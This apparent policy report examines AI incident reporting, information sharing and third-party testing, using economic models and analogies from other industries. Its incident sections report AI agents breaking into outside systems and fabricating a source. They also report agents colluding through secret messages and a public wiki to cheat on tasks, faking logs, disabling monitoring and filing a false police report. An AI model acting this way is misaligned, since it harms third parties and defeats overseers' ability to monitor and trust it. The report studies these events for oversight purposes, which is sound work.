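Ni and colleagues propose rewarding banks for accuracy. Each bank states the probability that a transfer is illegal, and once the truth is known, it receives a score of 1 minus the square of its error. A bank that believes the probability is 80% expects a score of 0.84 if it reports 80%, but only about 0.81 if it reports 64%. Exaggerating would also lower its expected score. This formula is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest estimate always earns the highest expected score. The reward would be lower regulatory penalties or better access to the shared system, and a bank would earn more the longer its warnings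 had been accurate before the truth emerged.

The regulator has to score innocent transfers as well as illegal ones. If banks earned credit only on transfers that proved to be illegal, each would do best to report every transfer as 100% likely to be illegal. Ni and colleagues say that banks earn credit when a transfer is confirmed as illegal, but their proof relies on scores for both outcomes.

They illustrate the scheme with a simulation that uses artificial data on more than a million bank transactions in seven markets, treating each market as one member of the pool. They measure welfare as the value of detection minus the members' costs, as a percentage of the best achievable result.

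| Arrangement | Members taking part | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | None | 53.7% |
| Voluntary sharing, no reward | 5 of 7 | 61.8% |
| Compulsory sharing, no reward | 7 of 7 | 56.4% |
| Sharing with the accuracy reward | 7 of 7 | 87.3% |

Forcing all seven members to share without a reward is barely better than no sharing, and worse than letting two of them stay out. When only the United States and China take part but receive the reward, welfare is 74.1%, much higher than when all seven share without it.

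In this simulation, welfare is almost three percentage points higher under the mandate than with no sharing, so the mandate does not backfire as the paper's title suggests. Voluntary sharing also beats no sharing, by eight points. The "backfiring mandate" proposition shows that *voluntary* sharing without a reward is worse than no sharing when competition is intense enough, but it does not show that a mandate can be. Its only result against a mandate is that, above some level of competition, compulsory full sharing does worse than the accuracy reward.

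The proposition comes close to assuming its conclusion. Ni and colleagues assume that reports become uninformative as competition intensifies, and that a system built on badly distorted reports detects less than banks working alone. Both assumptions are plausible, and they say a simpler model supports them, but in their own detection test, banks that moderately underreported still detected more by sharing than by working alone. They imposed the underreporting themselves by scaling down each bank's parameters by a fifth. Banks working alone missed 21.9% of illegal transfers, banks that shared but underreported missed 19.8%, and banks that shared honestly missed 10.4%. Honest sharing also doubled the rate of false alarms, from 2.8% to 5.7%.

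Rewarding AI developers in this way would be harder. The scheme only works if the truth about a transfer comes out whether or not the bank reported the risk, for example through a police investigation. If a model deceives its engineers and the developer keeps quiet, the truth may never come out, and the regulator would have nothing to score. Banks also handle enough transfers for lucky and unlucky guesses to even out. With only a handful of serious AI incidents a year, a careless developer could easily outscore a careful one by luck.

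The proof also works best when the pool has many members and none dominates. A bank's report then hardly changes how many investigations that bank faces, so it saves almost nothing by understating a risk. Each member has 2% of the influence in a pool of 50 equals, but 20% in a pool of five. Ni and colleagues extend the result to members with larger shares, but their upper limit on how much a member would distort its reports is about 12 times as high for five equal members as for 50.

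### Letting a rival go first

Developers can also learn from each other's products. If a rival releases a similar model and nothing terrible happens, a developer has some evidence that its own model is safe. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two developers that can each release a model now, or test it privately and decide later. In their setup, a release shows everyone whether the model is safe, and the developer can then withdraw an unsafe model without further harm.

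Suppose that a safe model earns $100 million in each of two periods if its developer has the market to itself, and that an unsafe one costs its developer $100 million. When both developers are in the market, they split the profits or losses, but a developer that releases first keeps 55% of the market if its rival follows. There is a 60% chance that the models are unsafe, and they are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. A private test catches an unsafe model three times out of four and never flags a safe one. Under Choi and colleagues' formulas, a developer's expected profits are:

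| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer releases now | $10 million | $2 million |
| Developer waits | $18 million | $6.9 million |

If the rival releases now, a developer that waits learns for free whether its own model is safe. There is a 40% chance that it is, in which case the developer enters the market and earns $45 million. Otherwise it stays out, so waiting earns an average of $18 million. Waiting is also better if the rival waits. Both developers therefore wait and expect $6.9 million each, although each would expect $10 million if both released now.

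If instead the first to release kept 90% of the market and tests caught 90% of unsafe models, both developers would release at once. They would expect $10 million each, even though waiting would have given them $14.3 million each. Choi and colleagues find that developers are most likely to wait for each other when their models carry similar risks, tests are poor and being first brings little advantage. The risk must also be high enough to make a developer hesitate, but not so high that nobody should release.

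When developers hold back to learn from each other, Choi and colleagues call it "insufficient entry", meaning less entry than would maximise the two companies' joint profits. The delay may still benefit the public. Choi and colleagues show that if an unsafe model would do enough harm to society, and the two periods matter about equally, it is best for society that both developers wait. In the first example, this holds once the harm from an unsafe release exceeds about 1.2 times the benefit that a safe one brings in each period, counting both profits and consumers' gains.

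Developers in the model keep their test results private. If the two developers in the first example instead waited and shared their results, an unsafe model would go undetected only if both tests missed it, a one-in-sixteen chance. Each developer could then expect $18.1 million, compared with $6.9 million when they test separately.

The model assumes, however, that tests are free. If a test cost $8 million, one developer might pay for it and expect a net profit of $4.5 million, while the other used the result without paying and expected $12.5 million. A second test would be worth another $5.6 million to each, which is together more than the test's cost but too little for either to pay for it alone, so they would stop at one.

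All these results depend on the assumptions that a release quickly reveals whether a model is safe and that an unsafe model can do no more harm once its developer withdraws it. A developer can't withdraw a model whose weights anyone can download, and some dangers might take years to appear. The developers in the theoretical model are also identical and can't spend money to make their AI models safer.

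### Relying on the next company in the chain

A company can free-ride on its customers too. Many businesses adapt another company's general-purpose model to build products for users such as hospitals or law firms. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that invests in a general-purpose model's performance and safety, and a specialist that then improves both before selling the product. The two share the revenue, and the regulator can set a minimum safety level for either or both.

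A weak minimum safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe. Suppose that without regulation the developer would bring safety up to 6 and the specialist would raise it to 10. If the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 9, the developer may stop at 3 because it knows the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist then stops at 9 instead of 10.

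Laufer and colleagues find that this happens only if the minimum is no higher than the safety level the companies would have reached anyway. They prove that such a minimum exists whenever the unregulated companies would invest in both safety and performance and costs rise with the square of investment, within certain limits. It can also happen when the rules cover both companies, but never when they cover only the developer.

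A well-chosen minimum safety requirement for each company can raise both safety and the two companies' profits. Without rules, the developer invests too little because it can't be sure the specialist will do its share. When the law binds both, each can invest knowing the other must too. Developers in a testing pool might welcome a mandate for the same reason, provided it covered the quality of their work.

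The result assumes that the regulator can measure safety as a single number and punish any shortfall. The state laws on frontier AI apply to developers, the safer target for a rule in this model, but they set no minimum level of safety. The model also assumes that the specialist builds on the safety it inherits, although Laufer and colleagues note that adapting an AI model can weaken its safeguards. If that happened often, a developer's early investment would be worth less, and it would be harder to tell who was free-riding on whom.

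### What the leading developers share

The leading developers' main attempt at sharing is the Frontier Model Forum's voluntary agreement of March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six companies that have tried it out: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The agreement covers:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, or ways of poisoning its training data.
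- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and information about who is behind them.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking or the ability to act autonomously.

The recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to design tests, improve safeguards or prepare for incidents. In the five-developer example, this restriction would reduce what a contributor loses to its rivals, but it can't eliminate the loss. An engineer who learns what a rival's model can do will still know it when planning the next product, and better safeguards also make a model easier to sell.

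The Frontier Model Forum says that sharing in the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. It doesn't say how many warnings the companies exchanged, who sent them or what the recipients changed. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, also found that details of how the agreement worked in practice were unclear. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether all six companies send warnings or some mainly receive them.

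Restricting the information to members keeps out some free-riders, because a developer outside the agreement has no right to it and can't just wait for others to supply it. xAI is not among the six companies, and the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared incident data with other companies. But the Frontier Model Forum wants to bring in more developers and distribute safety tools more widely, which would help more people and also let more companies benefit without contributing.

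The Frontier Model Forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties, lawsuits or new reporting duties. In California, for example, a rival's warning could lead a developer to check its own records and discover a critical safety incident, which it would then be legally required to report. The developer might have avoided that duty by staying out of the exchange.

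The Frontier Model Forum would generally leave near misses to voluntary exchanges between companies and reserve compulsory reports for more serious events. Arnold and Llerena want the law to cover important warning signs even when nobody has been hurt. The Forum represents companies that would have to file the reports, so it has an interest in keeping the requirement narrow. Its case for voluntary reporting would be more persuasive if it published enough about the exchange to show that members do report their near misses to each other.

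## How much do firms leave unreported?

During 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) repeatedly got into computers and websites that their developers had not meant them to touch. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of 18 September, says the public learned of these incidents from independent researchers, companies the agents had broken into, government evaluators and the developers' own announcements. The brief does not list compulsory reports to governments among these sources, although several governments already required such reports.

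An incident can go unreported for four reasons:

1. The developer doesn't detect it.
2. The developer detects it, but it falls outside the legal definition.
3. It arguably falls within the definition, but the developer reads the definition narrowly.
4. The developer knows that it should report the incident and conceals some or all of it.

Only concealment clearly breaches a duty to report. Leaving out an event that the law doesn't cover is lawful, so a larger fine would not deter it. Reading the law narrowly is a breach only if a court or regulator rejects that reading. Failing to notice an incident usually isn't a breach either, since California's deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident.

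### The incidents that became public

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | Notice to authorities | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model uploads a file to the internet | October 2025 | Apparently 25 May 2026 | Unclear | OpenAI, 16 September |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Anthropic, 30 July |
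| OpenAI's agents take over a German website | From May | Some weeks before 4 September | Unclear | Outside researchers, 4 September; OpenAI, 5 September |
| OpenAI's agents get into an Australian government health database | June | Unclear | Unclear | Press reports, 23 September |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | FBI, before OpenAI noticed; EU authorities, by 18 September | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |

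The column on authorities has so many gaps partly because California keeps incident reports confidential, so a developer could have filed one without the public knowing.

The Australian case appears in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit that four non-profits brought in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The June date comes from a separate lawsuit by the state of California, reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

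Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the three break-ins by Anthropic's models happened during badly configured tests. The non-profits' complaint alleges that Anthropic's models later sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and, in a separate case, got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The Philadelphia case became public by 12 October.

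The Swiss news agency AWP reported in *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken* that Google's and Meta's models also got into other companies' systems during tests. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

OpenAI has the longest list of known incidents, but journalists, state officials and independent researchers have also searched hardest for its mistakes. The list therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI's models misbehave more than its rivals' or that the company reports less.

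### Incidents the developer did not notice

Hugging Face detected the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company realised what had happened on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI published an account the next day.

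These dates suggest that OpenAI was slow to discover the attack but disclosed it promptly. Even New York's 72-hour rule, had it been in force and covered the attack, would have given OpenAI until 23 July to report it. But Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, two months before the attack. A duty to report warning signs might have alerted a regulator in time to act.

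Less dramatic incidents can stay hidden longer. In October 2025, an OpenAI model that couldn't find a source for an answer uploaded a file to a public hosting service and cited it. This seems to be a case that Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists as discovered on 25 May 2026. If so, OpenAI took about seven months to notice it and almost four more to publish it.

OpenAI found further incidents once it began reviewing its models' past activity. In late September, it disclosed that agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI said it had notified affected organisations. Other developers may have similar incidents in their records that nobody has looked for.

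A developer with poor monitoring has fewer reporting deadlines to meet under California's rule than one with good monitoring, because it discovers fewer incidents. An authority could remove this advantage by penalising firms for the breaches they missed, as in Laube and Böhme's model.

### Incidents outside the legal definition

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been hurt, so the breach could have qualified only under the category for models that deceive their developers.

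Arnold and Llerena examined each element of that category in July. They thought it could be argued that the agents had deceived OpenAI. They also thought the exception for evaluations might not apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability in a closed environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company. The hardest element to satisfy was "materially increased catastrophic risk", since the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

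Arnold and Llerena wrote before outsiders knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. They found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

Snow had given his office's view 16 days earlier. The new evidence strengthens the argument that the agents used deception, but it doesn't settle whether the breach demonstrated greater catastrophic risk. The emergency office could therefore reach the same conclusion. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Under the state's interpretation, OpenAI didn't break any reporting law by not filing.

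OpenAI notified EU authorities about the breach, according to GovAI, though it may have done so as a precaution rather than because European rules required it. But the EU's code of practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is hurt, which gives developers more reason to think they should report such an attack.

A stronger candidate for the deception category emerged in October. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI said it had discovered that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The states' definition specifically mentions subverting a developer's monitoring, though the incident would still have to meet the other elements. The confidentiality rules prevent outsiders from knowing whether OpenAI reported this discovery to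 California.

The law's high threshold also makes compliance hard to judge. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the emergency office received no reports all year, it could be because developers were ignoring the law or because nothing had met its definition of a reportable incident.

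### Incidents the developer decided not to count

OpenAI knew before the public did about its agents' activity on DseWiki, a German website for programmers that anyone can edit. Starting in May, the agents made more than 15,000 edits to the site, using it as a message board to swap ways of cheating on tasks and avoiding detection. A moderator began deleting the pages in June.

Outside researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the non-profit Nightingale, found the messages in late August and published their findings on 4 September. Reuters reported the same day that OpenAI officials had known for weeks (carried by NDTV as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*). OpenAI acknowledged the activity on 5 September.

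OpenAI later said it had not disclosed the activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that there is a real difference between the Hugging Face attack, which had security consequences for another company, and the wiki activity, which OpenAI saw as a research finding.

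Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, said that the agents' efforts to tamper with the website amounted to attempted hacking. OpenAI disagreed. If Olejnik is right, the case was a security incident, and OpenAI's main reason for not disclosing it does not hold.

OpenAI also said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. The Next Web objects that OpenAI had signed the EU code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. This objection is only partly fair, because a developer could reasonably doubt that unwanted edits to a wiki were serious enough to count.

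### OpenAI's voluntary deadlines

On 16 September, OpenAI announced a procedure for disclosing misalignment and published six incidents. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety teams then decide how much investigation it needs. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation.

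OpenAI sets no fixed deadline for complex cases, generally those involving third parties, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably count as complex. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but it has not promised to.

OpenAI took much longer to publish the six incidents than the new deadlines would suggest. It published one 38 days after discovering it on 9 August, and another 69 days after discovering it on 9 July. At least three more dated from 25 May, 114 days before publication. OpenAI had previously preferred to collect several examples and publish them together, so these delays don't show that it was hiding any particular case.

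The procedure covers more than the state laws in one respect, because OpenAI can publish an incident that hurt nobody. But OpenAI decides which cases to publish, and it faces no statutory fine for missing its own deadlines. Employees who think their managers have wrongly held back a case can appeal to senior leaders. OpenAI warned that the first six reports did not include every known case and could not show how often misalignment occurs.

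### The Midas Project's allegation

The clearest public accusation that a developer broke California's law is about missing risk assessments, not a missing incident report. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, as the law requires. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the framework commits OpenAI to assess each new model in four categories of risk, including loss of control, and to place it in one of three tiers for each.

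The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged in September that OpenAI had broken California's law at least three times by not publishing these assessments. The law requires developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI had given no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and said the newer document describes how its existing practices meet regulatory requirements. The Midas Project replied that the older policy does not include an assessment of loss of control.

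The dispute is over how to read a promise in OpenAI's own framework. If OpenAI did promise a tier in every category, an assessment under a different policy that omits a category looks like a poor substitute. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers without publishing them, in which case the dispute would be over what it had to disclose. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, so a regulator that accepted all three allegations could seek at most $3 million.

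### What would show concealment

To show that a company concealed an incident, an investigator has to establish what its staff knew and when. The public evidence from 2026 does not show that any AI developer knowingly withheld a legally required report.

Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators wanted to examine a broader pattern of agent activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Senator Josh Hawley wrote to the company on 9 September that it had "redacted many important details" and had recklessly continued testing, according to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). A company might redact details to protect its reputation or to avoid helping other attackers, and readers can't tell which from the redactions alone.

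OpenAI limited what METR and Redwood could examine in their investigation, which could otherwise have settled some of these questions. The investigation covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood agreed not to assess how well its safeguards worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to examine whether the company had acted appropriately given what it knew and when it knew it.

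The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did but not whether OpenAI had ignored an earlier warning. OpenAI had no legal duty to let them investigate, so the public learned more than it would have under the law alone. But a company that can choose the questions can leave out the ones most likely to embarrass it.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

State investigators have powers that METR and Redwood lacked. In September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and on 30 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into incidents involving the company's models.

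California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that his complaint alleges OpenAI told the state about more than 80 cases in which agents escaped its control in tests, but told the public about only 27. If both figures are right, OpenAI publicly disclosed about a third of the incidents it had recognised.

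That is the best available measure of the difference between what a developer knows and what it publishes. But it doesn't measure illegal underreporting, because no law required OpenAI to publish every loss of control in a test. IBTimes UK also notes that the 80 cases are incidents OpenAI reported to the state, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor.

Bonta's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. Because the suit claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, the state can pursue it without proving that the Hugging Face breach was a critical safety incident. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The penalties would total $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one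 violation by both defendants, but it could count violations differently. A court order restricting testing could cost OpenAI far more.

Bonta's office says OpenAI has left detailed questions unanswered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has cooperated. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. No court had ruled on the claims when the state sued.

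### Older duties that outsiders can check

In some older industries, investigators can compare a company's reports with a second record of the same events. These comparisons show that companies often leave known events unreported for long periods, and that deliberate concealment is only one of the reasons.

American car makers must regularly tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, about claims that blame their vehicles for deaths or injuries. The regulator uses the figures to look for defects. An audit of Honda's records found 1,729 claims that the company had not reported between 2003 and 2014. NHTSA announced a $70 million penalty in January 2015, half for these claims and half for failures to report warranty and similar claims.

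Honda blamed data-entry and computer-coding errors, and an overly narrow reading of what counted as written notice of a claim. Honda had the claims on file, but its reporting system did not pass them all on. An AI developer could have the same problem if an engineer who sees a model disable its monitoring doesn't tell the staff who file reports. The audit could not count injuries that never led to a claim, so the true number of unreported injuries could be higher.

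Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, comes closer to concealment. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise sent NHTSA the required crash reports but left out the dragging, which the car's own video showed.

Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024. That November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to pay another $500,000. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators the next morning. It blamed poor leadership and mistakes of judgement, and did not conclude that executives had set out to deceive the regulators.

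Cruise's investigators, unlike OpenAI's, could examine what employees knew and when. Their findings are a reason to doubt that a company's size will keep a secret safe, or that a report will be complete because many employees know the facts. The fines were a small part of Cruise's losses. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash, and the company's chief executive resigned.

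### Late reports about medical devices

Medical-device makers generally must report a death, serious injury or reportable malfunction to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning of it. In the BMJ study *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic, Redberg and colleagues (2025) measured how often manufacturers met this deadline. They compared the date each manufacturer said it had learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report, using about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022.

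| When the FDA received the report | Number of reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Dates missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

Among reports with usable dates, 16% were late, and two-thirds of those were more than 180 days late. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. There are so few frontier AI developers that one company with poor reporting could skew the overall figures even more.

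The manufacturers had detected these events and eventually accepted that they should report them, so the study measures lateness rather than failure to detect. It can't establish whether a manufacturer delayed deliberately, had an overwhelmed complaints department or changed its mind about whether an event was reportable. The manufacturers also supplied the dates when they learned of the events. If some gave dates later than the true ones, the study understates the delays. The study excludes events that nobody ever reported.

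### What employers leave out of injury logs

American employers must keep logs of work-related injuries and illnesses, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys a sample of employers to estimate national totals. Researchers can compare these figures with other records, such as workers' compensation claims, to estimate how many injuries are missing.

Suppose employers in a state log 400 injuries, workers claim compensation for 300, and 120 appear in both records. The logs then contain 40% of the claimed injuries. If they contain the same share of all injuries, the true total is 1,000 (400 divided by 0.4), and employers have left out 600. This method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many injuries are missing from both records.

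The method works only if appearing in one record doesn't make an injury more or less likely to appear in the other. Serious injuries are probably more likely to appear in both. If so, the overlap is too large and the method underestimates the total.

Rosenman and colleagues (2006) used several sets of records from Michigan in *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?* They found that the national system missed 61% of the state's work-related injuries and illnesses, or up to 68% with a capture-recapture estimate. Some cases were missed without employers breaking the rules, because some workers were outside the survey's scope and others may not have told their employers that they were hurt or ill.

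Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) came closer to measuring what employers themselves leave out. In *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, they compared the injury logs of 38 construction companies with medical claims from a shared insurance programme, and surveyed employees about how seriously their companies took safety. Companies that employees rated poorly left 81% of eligible injuries out of their logs, compared with 47% for companies rated well.

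The companies that took safety less seriously therefore had less complete logs, and a regulator who ranked companies by logged injuries alone could have mistaken some of the worst for the best. The study can't show that a poor safety climate causes underreporting, since bad management might cause both. Either way, regulators could make the same mistake with AI developers, because one that reports many incidents may simply be looking harder and reporting more honestly than its rivals.

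Pressure on the people who record injuries is another cause of underreporting. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed occupational health practitioners in 2009, and more than half of those who replied said that company officials had pressed them to play down injuries or illnesses. Many also said that workers feared punishment for reporting. Practitioners with complaints may have been more likely to answer the survey, so the share among all practitioners could be lower.

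### Why there is no underreporting rate for AI

Researchers cannot calculate how much AI developers leave unreported, because no count exists of all the reportable incidents that occurred. OpenAI's 80 cases are only the ones it recognised and reported to one state, and its rivals have not published comparable totals.

Even complete company records would not settle what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or as separate unauthorised actions by about 700 agents, and the case of the German website could count as one incident or as more than 15,000 edits. The non-profits suing the developers refer to thousands of cyberattacks and similar events under investigation, while Bonta refers to 80 known incidents at OpenAI. These figures cover different companies and may use different units, so comparing them reveals little about what each company is withholding.

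Independent searches can find some incidents without the developers' help. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected more than 183,000 transcripts of conversations with AI systems that people had posted on X. It searched them for signs that a system had covertly pursued a goal its user or developer did not intend, or had shown related behavior such as ignoring direct instructions. It identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

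Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing such behaviour rose only 1.7-fold, so growing public interest probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But wider use of AI agents could explain some of it, and an incident is counted only if a user notices the behaviour and posts it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also point out that databases built from news reports favour dramatic events, and that nobody monitors this kind of behaviour across all AI models.

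Researchers can't yet combine these sources with developers' reports the way Rosenman and colleagues combined injury records. Posts on X mostly describe products that customers use, whereas many of the incidents OpenAI disclosed happened inside its own tests. The two lists would barely overlap even if every developer reported everything it knew, so a capture-recapture estimate would greatly overestimate the number of missing incidents.

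California's first anonymised summary of incident reports is due in 2027. It could show how many reports the state received, but not how many incidents developers missed, hid or decided not to count.

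## Who should choose and pay the testers?

Outside testers can find problems that a developer has missed or would rather not report. But in most current arrangements the developer chooses the testers, decides what they may see, and often pays them. A tester that wants more work from the same developer has a reason to be lenient.

### How to pass a test without being safe

The simplest way for a developer to weaken a compulsory test is to hire a lenient tester. Suppose a damning report would cost an auditor $5 million in future profit from that developer. If there is a 10% chance that someone exposes a lenient report, the auditor profits from leniency unless exposure would cost it more than $50 million. If someone other than the developer assigns the auditor, the $5 million is no longer at stake, and a much smaller penalty will keep the auditor honest.

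A developer that can hire several testers and publish only one report doesn't need a dishonest tester to get a favorable one. If four testers work independently and each has an even chance of finding a hazard, there is a 94% chance that at least one misses it.

A developer can also give a good tester too little time or access, as OpenAI did when it limited the questions that METR and Redwood could examine after the Hugging Face attack. It can also submit a different version of the model from the one its own staff use. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.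 Apollo wants developers to let evaluators work inside their companies and hopes to be one of those evaluators, so it has an interest in the argument. But the attack did come from agents in one of OpenAI's own tests, and a check just before release would have missed it.

If a developer knows the test questions, it can prepare its model for them. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Cheng, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) warns about data contamination, in which test material ends up in a model's training data, and about developers that report only some of their results. Even accidental contamination makes a model look better than it is.

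Fortune (2026) published a complaint that the public cannot independently tell a developer with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one, because the companies that build the models also decide what counts as passing.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay inspectors comes from factories in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The state's High Court introduced the audits because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors could lose their certification for filing a false report and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

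Despite these safeguards, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. At a textile plant, the most common type, a proper audit would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors had presumably not taken all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to hire a private auditor. They randomly chose 233 for the new system and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

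- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

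Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of the plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles were over the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

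Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from cleaner waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

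The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because most of the plants that reduced their pollution were far above it. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst polluters, so honest audits changed the behaviour of the plants most at risk of those penalties.

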